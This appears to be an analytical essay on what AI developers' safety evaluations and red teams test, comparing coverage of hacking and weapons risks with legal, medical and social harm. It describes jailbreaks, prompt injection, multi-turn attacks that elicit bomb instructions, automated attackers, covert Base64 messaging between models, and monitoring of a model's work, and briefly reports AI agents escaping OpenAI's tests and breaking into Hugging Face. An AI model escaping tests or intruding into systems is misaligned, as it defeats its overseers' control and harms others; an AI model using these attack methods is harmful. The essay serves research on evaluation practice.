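The tally below covers the sections on safe responses, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, and a prompt injection is an instruction meant to override the model's legitimate ones, often placed in a web page or document. Each harm that OpenAI names as the subject of an evaluation counts as one test. A harm counts again if OpenAI tests it separately for teenagers or by a different method. The tally omits sets that mix several harms, such as the image tests.

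| Field | Tests counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health and relationships | Self-harm; self-harm among under-18s; eating disorders; emotional reliance | 4 |
| Violence | Hidden violent intent; gore; jailbreaks for violence | 3 |
| Other limits for teenagers | Sexual content; age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 2 |
| Computer security | Jailbreaks for hacking; direct prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; an outside prompt-injection test | 4 |
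| Biology | Jailbreaks for biological harm | 1 |
| Law | None | 0 |

Nine of the 14 tests in these sections concern personal or social harm. But of the seven points that OpenAI puts first, as the most important things to know about the launch, six concern hacking ability, resistance to attack, or whether the model stays within its instructions and can be monitored. The last concerns how the model responds in sensitive conversations, including those with teenagers. The tally leaves out the chapters on dangerous capabilities and alignment, which would add mostly technical tests.

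The number of tests is also a poor guide to their size, since a single test could involve fifty conversations or five thousand. OpenAI checked Astra's conduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that uses its own coding agent every day has a huge supply of realistic coding tasks and no comparable supply of legal ones. This is one of the clearer ways a developer's own work can shape its safety tests, even if no one there thinks coding matters more than law.

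Tests drawn from conversations with users can cover subjects that engineers would not have thought of. OpenAI built its main set of content tests from difficult examples in real use, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. The company acknowledges that this selection makes the scores a poor guide to how often things go wrong in practice.

However, OpenAI grades these conversations mainly by the share of responses that its safety policies don't disallow. This works for instructions on self-harm, because the policies forbid them. But a polite, confident answer that gives a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal presumably breaks no such rule, so it would count as safe. The test set could therefore include real legal conversations without the test measuring legal harm.

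The contents page of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists a chapter on health, separate from those on disallowed content and attacks, with a section on the medical benchmark HealthBench. OpenAI also ran HealthBench on Astra, and 19 days after the release it corrected the published scores because of a misconfiguration. Medicine, like law, is outside developers' own field, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why law is absent from the tally.

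### What other cards add

Anthropic also tests both kinds of harm. Its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 reports on prompts about user wellbeing, bias and child safety. For the later Claude Fable 5.1 and the related Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four hacking evaluations in its summary alone: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

Companies' responses to bad results can differ more than the tests do, even when the results appear in similar tables. Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic released it anyway, dealt with most of the problem by changing the standing instructions in its own app, and planned to address the rest in training future models. Those instructions don't automatically apply when another company builds a product on the model. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, required safeguards even for use inside the company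 once OpenAI found that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored all its work with tools and paused jobs that didn't comply. The two cases involve different companies and very different dangers, so some difference in response is reasonable.

An older model card, from Google's Gemini 2.5 series, has a similar emphasis. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that eight of its 17 pages covered severe risks, two covered other safety evaluations and half a page covered outside tests. Page counts are a crude measure, since a complicated hacking test takes more explaining than a refusal rate.

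The pattern seems to extend beyond the biggest laboratories, though the evidence is limited. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found words related to information security for 288 models, words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, and words related to harmful bias for 183. These words don't show that a model was tested, because many safety sections contain only general warnings. Probably fewer than half of the models had any real test for weapons risk. The more reliable finding is that the amount of safety language depends on who developed the model, which seems to reflect house style, and has almost nothing to do with how many people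 download it.

### The outside evaluators

Developers run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* classes 68% of evaluations as internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or just over two per system card. Internal and external evaluations together average only seven per card. Part of Astra's card alone contains twice that many by the counting rule above, so the mapping must either use larger units or include many short cards. Its percentages describe the evaluations that companies cite, not how much work went into each one.

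The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. A small set of charities, companies and governments provides much of the funding, and the concentration is greater than chance would produce. The mapping covers evaluators and funders but not the fields tested, so its 68% figure can't show whether outsiders fill the gaps in the companies' coverage.

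The specialities of the best-known outside evaluators suggest that they mostly don't extend testing beyond the risks companies already consider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of private evaluators, often focused on particular risks, and gives four examples. METR is best known for testing how well models work on their own, Apollo Research for testing deception, SecureBio for biology and Irregular for hacking. Together they cover most of the risks in the companies' frameworks, and none of them specialises in law, medicine or personal relationships. Government institutes in the United States and Britain do some of the remaining outside testing. Companies can bring in outside experts, such as SecureBio's biologists, but they seem to do so mainly for risks already in their frameworks.

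New rules will probably increase outside testing without much changing the subjects it covers. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains, the EU code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and Illinois will require large developers to pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they follow the state's law. Company policies are looser. Anthropic's provides for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". The paper recommends that evaluators working inside companies begin with monitoring of AI agents, security controls on those agents, and alignment. These are sensible priorities after agents escaped from OpenAI's tests and broke into Hugging Face, but all three are technical subjects.

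### How much companies report about social harm

Reuel and colleagues provide the broadest measure of what companies publish about social harm. They examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with too little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the method and put the results in context. They used a modified scale for environmental impact and financial costs.

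Two annotators independently scored 390 of the items and gave exactly the same score 85% of the time, so the scores are fairly consistent. But they measure how thoroughly developers reported their tests, so a badly designed test could earn a 3 if the developer described it fully.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64, but the comparison favours third parties. A company's release report gets a zero for every subject it omits. The third-party sources were mostly papers and leaderboards that the researchers found by searching for each subject, and they seem to have counted only towards the subjects they addressed. Otherwise, papers about toxic language would also have to report on electricity and wages for the average to reach 2.64. Much of the gap therefore reflects subjects that companies left out, rather than poor explanations of the tests they do report.

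The scores for later company reports support the same conclusion. Reuel and colleagues' data contain 1,302 first-party scores from release and 191 from later. Their quarterly figures imply an average of about 0.56 at release. If the 0.77 is a simple average of all the first-party scores, the later ones must average about 2.2, which is close to the outsiders' figure. When companies return to a social subject after a launch, they tend to explain it properly, but by then people may have been using the model for a long time. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

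A regression checks whether the gap could be due to other differences, such as the year, the country, the developer, or whether anyone can download the model. Its coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds of a higher score:

odds for a company report = odds for an outside report × e^β

For bias, β is −3.64, so the odds for a company report are about 2.6% of those for an otherwise similar outside report. If the outside report has a 95% chance of scoring at least 2 (odds of 19 to 1), the company report has a 33% chance (odds of about 0.5 to 1). The coefficients for the first six subjects range from −2.22 for financial costs to −4.66 for unequal performance, and all are clearly below zero.

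Working conditions are the exception, because the main model doesn't show whether companies report more or less on them than outsiders do (coefficient −0.03, 95% interval −3.14 to 2.44). A version that allows for differences between annotators shows a probable gap. Hardly anyone reports on working conditions, and only about 15 of the 186 release reports mention them. The regression can't correct for the different treatment of silence, so its coefficients probably exaggerate how much worse companies are at explaining the tests they run.

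### The decline and the late rise

Reporting on social harm became less detailed as more companies released models. These yearly averages come from combining Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models:

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
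| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, first nine months | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The researchers also found declines between successive models from the same company at Meta, Google and Anthropic, so new developers who report very little could explain at most part of the overall decline. Meta, for example, reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study.

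The average score then rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third. The score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 and for sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36, while the score for environmental costs fell slightly. Only 11 models appeared in that quarter, so two or three thorough reports could account for most of the increase. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models, which began in August, may also explain it. The study ends too early to show whether the rise lasted.

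Staff expertise does not easily explain which subjects companies cover best. OpenAI averaged 1.47 for bias and 1.29 for sensitive content, but 0.24 for financial costs. Anthropic averaged 1.33 for sensitive content and 0.22 for financial costs. Both scored higher on social subjects such as hate speech than on costs, even though a company knows its own computing bills better than anyone else does. Secrecy explains the low scores for costs much better than ignorance does, since a rival could learn a lot from those bills.

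Companies that attend to catastrophic risk don't necessarily attend to social harm either. Anthropic had the highest score of the 12 companies in the review by Stelling and colleagues, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. But Cohere scored higher on social reporting, averaging 1.00 to Anthropic's 0.51. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and has worked on many languages, which may be why it scored 2.0 on unequal performance. Two companies are too few to establish a trade-off between the two kinds of safety work.

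### Why companies test what they test

The interviews Reuel and colleagues held in autumn 2025 are the nearest thing to direct evidence of motive. Five of the ten interviewees worked for companies, two for non-profit groups, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation.

Someone at a university gave the best-known explanation for the attention to sensitive content. Businesses worry about their reputation, this person said, and concentrate on toxicity because it is "in the corporate risk management model", while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. A screenshot of a chatbot using a racial slur is easier for a manager to imagine and explain to a board than a small difference in the quality of answers given to two groups. But this is an outsider's account of how managers think. An employee who works on model design also said that sensitive content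 gets very intensive evaluation, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic, but didn't give the same reason.

Another company employee, who works on evaluation at a startup, gave an answer closer to the familiarity claim. They said there was "more knowledge and visibility" around sensitive content, and therefore more attention to measuring it, while the other categories were vague and hard to measure. Knowledge seems to influence testing here, but it is knowledge of a kind of harm and how to measure it, which people can acquire without training in the field. The answer also mixes familiarity with ease of measurement.

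A non-profit interviewee also said there were too few researchers to carry out social evaluations, and wanted better ways for people without technical backgrounds to contribute their experiences. A company evaluator said that designing new methods took an enormous amount of time. A laboratory with few people who could design such a test may leave the subject untested even when nobody there thinks it unimportant. This version of the familiarity claim is more modest and more believable than the idea that engineers only care about engineering.

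Politics also plays a part. The employee who works on model design said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". But the scores for bias had more than tripled in the quarter when the interviews began, so that employee's company may not have been typical.

The interviews have a further weakness as evidence of motive. The interview guide called for showing people charts of the reporting trends and then asking why the trends were happening. So the answers are partly explanations of a pattern the interviewees had just seen, and some are about companies where they had never worked. Records of how companies chose which tests to fund would be much better evidence, but no company has published many of them.

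### What companies publish as research

Companies also publish research papers, which could fill gaps in their system cards. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, with the help of an OpenAI model.

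Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones dealt with what the researchers call high-stakes areas, which include medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation, copyright, coding errors and made-up facts. Because the academic share is also low, commercial pressure is unlikely to be the main reason for the neglect. Something common to both groups probably matters more, such as shared training, a preference for problems that are easy to measure, or competition for space at the same conferences.

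The gap is much wider in medicine, where Strauss and colleagues' table lists 9 corporate papers and 53 academic ones (their text gives 57). The universities produced between two and three times as many papers as the companies, depending on whether one counts safety papers or all papers, so their greater output alone can't explain a nearly sixfold difference. Several of the universities, including Stanford and the University of Washington, have medical schools, so their AI researchers can find doctors to work with more easily than researchers at a software company can. This is what one would expect if access to expertise affects what people study, though medical schools also have patient data and grants that companies may lack.

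It isn't clear what total the percentages are based on, because 6% of the 795 academic safety papers would be about 48, fewer than the medical papers alone. The researchers found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would miss a paper that tests medical answers without using one of those words, and could wrongly count one that only mentions medicine as a possible use.

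The study also leaves out system cards and any work that companies keep private. It would not count the health chapters in OpenAI's system cards, or HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, just after the study period ended. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. When a company publishes little in a field, an outside critic therefore cannot tell whether it does no work there or does the work without sharing it.

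Limited access to data may explain part of universities' own low share. The companies hold the conversation logs that would show how people rely on a model and what goes wrong. Strauss and colleagues note that even Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting privacy, covered people who used the company's app but not business customers who reached the model through other software. A law professor who wanted to know how often a tenants' advice service built on Claude gives wrong deadlines would have to get the records from the service itself.

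## Who does the red teaming

A developer whose staff know little about law or medicine can bring in experts, often as members of a red team. OpenAI's outside testers, the best-documented example, have included people with expertise in law and healthcare since GPT-4, which is difficult to reconcile with the simplest version of the familiarity claim. But OpenAI's own staff usually decide what to test first, and the published figures don't show how much work went into each field.

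### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before it released GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, reports that more than 50 took part. They came mainly from 13 fields: fairness, alignment research, online platform moderation, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare.

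OpenAI gives two main reasons for choosing these areas. Researchers had already seen some of the risks in earlier AI systems, and users were increasingly interested in applying language models to some of the fields. The second reason is closer to commercial demand than to familiarity. OpenAI picked testers to fit the areas it had chosen, so if familiarity influenced that choice, it was its staff's familiarity rather than the testers'.

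OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that most testers had advanced degrees or industry experience and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably affected how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its recruitment probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

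OpenAI comes close to conceding the familiarity claim here, but it is describing familiarity with a risk rather than with a subject. Developers already worried about biological weapons, for example, without knowing the subject well. A housing lawyer might worry more about missed court dates, but a company looking for people who have researched known AI risks would be unlikely to find that lawyer. OpenAI was also relying on its own judgement, and didn't measure how much the bias affected its results.

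Later red teams were much larger, and OpenAI described them in different ways:

| Model | Outside testers | What OpenAI reports about their expertise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | More than 50 | 13 main fields, including law and healthcare |
| GPT-4o (2024) | More than 100 | 26 fields that testers reported themselves, including law and healthcare |
| GPT-5 (2025) | More than 400 | Priority topics, and the backgrounds of one team of 25 |

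OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes testers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages between them. This suggests OpenAI tried to correct the Western bias it had acknowledged a year earlier. But a group with many nationalities and languages can still come mostly from the same few professions.

### What a list of fields leaves out

The 26 fields on the GPT-4o list range from anthropology to steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside other content. The same 26 fields, in the same order, appeared in OpenAI's 2023 announcement inviting experts to join its Red Teaming Network. Perhaps applicants ticked their fields on a form, and OpenAI later listed every field that someone had ticked. The list therefore shows what expertise OpenAI wanted, and probably that at least one tester claimed each kind, but not that the testing covered every field.

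OpenAI's list of fields doesn't show how many testers worked in each one. One psychologist who had studied persuasion and child safety could account for three entries. The list would also be the same if 25 fields had one tester each and all the other testers were computer scientists.

The hours each tester worked could vary just as much. OpenAI told applicants to the network that as little as five hours a year would be valuable, and that it wouldn't ask every member to test every model. A lawyer who spent one afternoon on GPT-4o and a security specialist who spent three months on it would each add one field to the list.

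For GPT-5, OpenAI reports a total of more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside testers, or about 12.5 hours each. The total is roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. In 12.5 hours, a lawyer could try a few dozen realistic problems from one area of one country's law. The hours may also have varied widely between testers, because OpenAI used specialist testing groups as well as individuals.

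It is even harder to tell which fields' testers had the most influence. GPT-4o's testers worked in four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. That makes 170 places for a little over 100 testers, which means many must have taken part in more than one phase. Early testers could affect safeguards that OpenAI was still building, while those who joined only in the last phase tested a nearly finished product. OpenAI doesn't report which fields the first ten testers came from.

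Testers also don't necessarily work on the subject they know best. OpenAI lists the topics that GPT-4o's testers covered, including violence, disinformation, bias, privacy, impersonation, copyright and abilities in the natural sciences. Legal and medical advice aren't on the list. GPT-4o's main new feature was spoken conversation, so it made sense to concentrate on risks from speech. A tester with a law degree may have spent the whole project trying to make the model imitate someone's voice.

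### How OpenAI chooses what to test

Ahmad and colleagues describe how the company sets priorities for red teaming. Before a campaign begins, staff consider where early tests suggest the model has become more capable, which subjects have caused problems under the company's content policies, how people are likely to use the product, and other relevant context. From this, they form hypotheses about who might harm whom, and how. Outside testers can then make the plan more specific or add to it.

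This procedure could keep a neglected field neglected even if nobody at the company is biased against it. If OpenAI has never tested advice on tenancy law, it has no early results showing that the model's advice has changed. If it has no policy on such advice, the subject can't have caused a policy problem. A new field is most likely to be tested because of expected use, since OpenAI can see that many people ask its models about their leases.

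GPT-4's system card lists 13 fields that its testers came from, but the priorities Ahmad and colleagues give for the model are narrower. Their examples are the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. These examples leave out law and healthcare, which were among the testers' fields. This is good evidence that a list of testers' backgrounds is a poor guide to what a company considers most important.

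OpenAI gave more weight to misinformation and to bias in how pictures represent people when it tested DALL-E 3, its image generator. Its staff can't have changed much between the two projects, so the change in priorities probably came from the product. This counts against the idea that engineers always steer tests towards technical subjects. OpenAI may instead have been responding to expected harm, or protecting its reputation, since offensive pictures spread easily.

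An appendix to the paper includes medicine and law among the areas a red team might test. The questions for the two fields are almost identical, covering what the model can and can't do, whether it has become more overconfident, and whether it makes up more facts, particularly citations. An AI researcher with no legal training could ask all of these and check whether a citation exists. A practising lawyer would probably also ask whether the model had identified which country the user lives in, or a deadline that was about to pass.

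By contrast, the questions on cybersecurity mention particular activities, such as finding bugs and writing targeted phishing emails. The people who wrote them seem to have had a more concrete idea of what goes wrong in computer security, which may be a small sign that familiarity influenced the questions. But the questions on the natural sciences are as general as those on law, and the paper presents all of them as illustrations that testers should help to shape.

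Staff also decide what happens to the findings. Ahmad and colleagues explain that after a campaign the company checks which examples its existing policies cover and whether they break them. When no policy applies, staff have to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Subtly wrong legal advice found by a lawyer would often need this extra step, but a recipe for explosives would not.

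GPT-4's testers found that it could read and write Base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then paid for further tests of whether one model could encode a message and another could decode it. Engineers could see at once why this mattered and how to measure it. OpenAI also built automated tests for GPT-4 that covered content-policy categories such as hate speech, self-harm advice and help with illegal acts. It could rerun these tests on each new version during training, so they probably had more lasting influence than a tester's written comment about legal advice.

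### Expert surveys and automated attackers

OpenAI has since added a method that gives experts more control over the task. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) calls it subject-matter expert probing. Experts try the model on realistic tasks from their own field, then answer a structured survey about how well it did. By contrast, OpenAI uses "red teaming" to mean trying to break particular safeguards.

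The company's example is a panel that tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on biology. The experts made up their own scenarios and used a version of the model trained not to refuse harmful requests. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and a novice.

This method works well for unfamiliar fields because the company doesn't need to know what a realistic task looks like. It works less well when experts have to estimate how much a novice would gain. People who have done something for years tend to forget which steps are difficult, and they may overlook help that a beginner would find essential. A trial with novices would test this better, though it would cost more and could be dangerous.

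The same method would work for law with few changes. OpenAI could ask 20 tenancy lawyers to pose problems like their clients' and score the advice. But the company describes expert surveys as a supplement to tests under its Preparedness Framework, and its independent evaluations also concentrate on severe risks. It consults clinicians about health and wellbeing through separate advisory groups.

OpenAI also controls what these outsiders can publish. Under their contracts, assessors need written approval to publish research based on the work, and must keep results from unreleased models confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review. It offers to pay all assessors, regardless of their results. Some secrecy is necessary when people test for dangerous abilities,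 but a tester who thought the company had neglected a subject might not be free to explain why in public.

OpenAI's test of GPT-5 on planning violent attacks has the best description of who did the red teaming. The company recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. They planned imaginary attacks using GPT-5 and the older o3 side by side, without being told which was which, and rated which gave the safer answers. They preferred GPT-5 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval of 63.7% to 66.5%.

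The interval is narrow because the testers made so many comparisons. If each was counted separately, the interval's width implies about 4,500 comparisons, or 180 per person. The interval probably understates the uncertainty about what other specialists would think, since 25 people with similar careers may share the same blind spots. Still, police work and military planning are very different from software engineering, and OpenAI matched its testers closely to the risk. OpenAI could do the same for eviction or divorce, so unfamiliarity isn't an adequate reason to leave a field out.

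Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also tested GPT-5. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's AI Red Team used more than 70 of its own security and safety experts from several disciplines, along with software that generated almost a million hostile conversations. The team covered 18 kinds of harm in three groups: dangerous capabilities, harmful content, and psychological and social harm. The last group included emotional dependence and poor responses to people in crisis.

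Microsoft's team judged GPT-5 safer than o3 in the first two groups, but found that it could improve at recognising some kinds of distress. OpenAI had found similar problems in its own tests of earlier models. So a team that OpenAI describes as security and safety experts covered social harm and found a weakness there. OpenAI doesn't list the team's disciplines, so some members may have had clinical training. Microsoft and OpenAI are closely linked, and their practices may not be typical of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or other developers.

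By 2026, OpenAI's descriptions of human testers focused more on severe risks. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) highlights red teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 partners who used the model before its release. Those partners may work in many fields and notice problems that no red team looked for. But they use the model to get work done, so they are less likely to notice a plausible error than someone searching for one.

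Automated attackers now do much of the red teaming as well. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreak prompts written by AI models, including one called GPT-Red. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that hadn't helped produce Astra's training data, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks. Other automated attackers held longer conversations and adapted to Astra's answers.

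Automation makes it easy to run many attempts, but staff still have to choose the goal and define success. An automated attacker set up to obtain malware can try thousands of approaches without revealing that the model gives bad advice on child custody. Automation could help with unfamiliar fields if specialists set the goals and wrote the grading criteria. Without specialists, it will mostly produce more tests of subjects the company already tests.

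### The people who make public datasets

Many researchers outside the large companies use red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts or conversations written to draw harmful answers from a model, so the choices of a few dataset makers can affect many later tests. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created such datasets or used them in their research.

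The interviewers searched mainly on Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two sites where AI researchers share their work, and identified 107 suitable datasets and repositories. They ranked the people behind them by downloads, citations and similar signs of influence, and invited 76. All 22 who accepted had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, three came from industry and one was in high school.

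Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search problem. The number of possible prompts is far too large to try them all, so the researcher looks for an efficient way to find those that make the model misbehave. A common measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacks that produce a harmful answer ÷ attacks tried

This is a sensible way to study whether someone can get past a model's refusals. It is much less suited to studying reliance harm, because a tenant who asks an honest question isn't attacking anything. The rate also counts a rude joke and a workable recipe for poison equally unless the researcher adds a measure of severity. The other two interviewees saw red teaming as a classification problem, such as detecting hate speech, which also requires someone to decide in advance what counts as harmful.

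Nineteen of the 22 tested single prompts rather than conversations. One who did study conversations explained that a model may refuse to describe how to build a bomb when asked directly, but give instructions after several messages that conceal the purpose. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English. For professional advice, single prompts leave out an even more basic step, since a good lawyer or doctor usually asks several questions before answering.

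The interviewees often had to make judgements outside their training. One removed about 100 prompts from HarmBench, a widely used dataset, because its labels didn't match his understanding of copyright violation. Another, working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law differed between the two countries. A third said that a machine couldn't reliably judge instructions for making poison gas and the task needed professionals.

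Yet none of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. One had worked with biologists on drug discovery and another with cognitive scientists on a different project, so a lack of contacts can't be the whole explanation. Academic rewards may matter more. A participant with a background in machine learning disliked research that consisted of rewriting prompts because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". A student who needs to publish a new method might find writing careful questions about benefits law equally unrewarding.

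Reusing a dataset spreads the choices made in building it. Ten of the interviewees relied on existing datasets, which usually meant accepting someone else's categories of harm. Several found the prompts repetitive, and one said that BeaverTails, with about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs, contained many rewordings of the same harmful act. If the original dataset leaves out a field, papers that build on it may leave it out too, without anyone deciding that the field is unimportant.

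One participant who selected examples from existing data mostly chose requests for help with illegal acts, which he called "most important and most straightforward". He included fewer false stories about celebrities because he thought them less severe. His reasons combine severity with convenience, as OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk do, and don't include familiarity with the subject.

The sample was self-selected and mostly academic. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted, compared with 19 of the other 60, so the study may be a poor guide to how company teams work. The search also favoured computer scientists, because a hospital team that tested a chatbot and published in a medical journal might never appear on either site. Even if the 22 interviewees had been a random sample, as many as 13% of all dataset makers could have had some other background.

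The study excluded projects on code generation, security exploits, mathematics and images, so it can't show how much red teaming is about software. But the exclusion makes the result on backgrounds more striking, because everyone left was a computer scientist even after the most technical projects were removed. The study supports the claim that one profession writes most of the popular tests, but it would need a comparison group from other professions to show that this affects the choice of subjects.

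### How organisations limit their red teams

Hiring people with the right knowledge may achieve little if the organisation doesn't want to hear what they find. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, the first two to refine their questions. Of the other 15, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two on government projects.

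Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it started just before release. By then, a serious finding can delay the launch. One tester and his colleagues broke into a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors connected to it. He said that managers eventually ordered them to stop because they wanted the defending team to win, a problem that more expertise would not have solved.

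Outside rules sometimes determined what teams tested. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make it produce them. Another participant's team at a social media company divided a list of keywords among its four members and discussed nothing else. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company didn't want to be the worst in its industry at complying with safety rules, but was content to be the second worst. Legal pressure is a much better explanation than staff knowledge for what these teams tested.

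The teams also had little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A red team staffed this way will have little knowledge of medicine or law, and probably not much experience of software either.

One participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults related to that training, which makes them less creative and easier to defend against. This is some of the most direct evidence that knowledge can narrow what people test, but it is one person's opinion rather than a comparison of what insiders and outsiders found. It also concerns familiarity with a particular system, which is slightly different from the problem the critics suggest.

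Experts from the relevant field had blind spots too. An engineer working on an AI therapy product said psychologists had helped design it but didn't understand how people would react to a chatbot. Long clinical questionnaires made users impatient or anxious, so the team shortened them. That may have made the product easier to use, but shortening a questionnaire can also make it less accurate. The psychologists might have described this differently. The example suggests neither group could have tested the product well alone.

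*Organization Matters* covers a small group of participants in China. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The paper's findings about late testing and pressure from managers could easily apply elsewhere, but the keyword lists partly reflect Chinese rules on online content.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue more broadly that companies have narrowed red teaming to a search for technical faults in models. They trace the practice to Prussian war games, in which officers tested whether a whole plan made sense. In their view, an AI red team should begin before anyone builds the product and ask whether the problem needs AI at all. The team should include policy experts, who can spot conflicts with regulations, and specialists who understand the setting where people will use the product.

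The interviews in China support their complaint about timing, since most of those teams started too late to question the design. The evidence on who does the testing is weaker. Majumdar and colleagues say that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of law, language, history, ethics and society, but their source is an earlier publication, not their own data. At least one company, OpenAI, has also recruited well beyond its own engineers.

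A wider remit also has drawbacks. Red teamers who review company governance have less time to attack the model, and technical attacks can cause serious damage. Many of the paper's practical suggestions, such as continuous monitoring and standard lists of attack methods, come from cybersecurity. Those could considerably improve the testing of AI products without involving any nurses or social workers.

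### Whether experts find different faults

People who argue for hiring specialists assume that specialists find faults that generalists miss. A fair experiment would give both groups the same model, instructions and number of hours, and have other specialists check the findings without knowing who had made them. OpenAI's campaign on violent attacks had no generalists to compare its specialists with, and the two interview studies asked people about their work without measuring what they found.

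The overlap between the groups' findings would be as informative as the totals. Suppose that specialists find 40 faults, generalists find 30, and 10 appear on both lists. Together they have found 60. If the groups search independently and every fault is equally easy to find, a method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of the total:

estimated faults = specialists' faults × generalists' faults ÷ faults in common = 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120

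About half the faults would remain undiscovered. If only two faults appeared on both lists, the formula would estimate a total of 600. That would be better evidence that the groups notice different things than that the model has 600 faults, because people with different training don't search independently in the way the formula assumes.

Specialists probably have their largest advantage in recognising faults in a model's output. Anyone can see that an insult is offensive, but a generalist may miss a wrong deadline for an appeal because it looks just like a right one. Conversely, one of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a model may respond to a request for bomb instructions with inaccurate or fictional steps, so a tester who can't tell the difference will report a danger that doesn't exist.

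This advantage should grow as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2024 that as a model's reasoning became more sophisticated, people would need more knowledge to judge the risk of its answers. A generalist can catch many of a model's obvious mistakes, but once most of its legal advice is sound, the remaining errors may be noticeable only to a practitioner in that area of law.

Experts in a field are not necessarily good at testing AI models. A doctor may recognise a dangerous answer but not know how to make the model produce one, while an experienced attacker may get the answer without recognising the danger. OpenAI found that its field experts struggled to use the most basic version of GPT-4, which only continued a piece of text, so it focused on versions that could follow instructions.

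Pairing the two is one solution, and written guidance is a cheaper one. Ren and colleagues cite research in which prompt templates helped people with no red-teaming experience do better. Specialists can similarly make their knowledge reusable by writing grading criteria, as physicians have done for medical tests. Generalists or automated graders can then apply those criteria to far more answers than the specialists have time to read, though they will still miss any fault the criteria don't cover.

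## Biological weapons risk, tested with outside experts

Biology fits least well with the claim that safety evaluations favour the fields developers know best. Most people who build AI models studied computing, mathematics or physics, yet biological weapons are among the dangers their companies test for most heavily. The companies had few staff who knew the subject, so they got much of the expertise from outside.

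### How much testing there is

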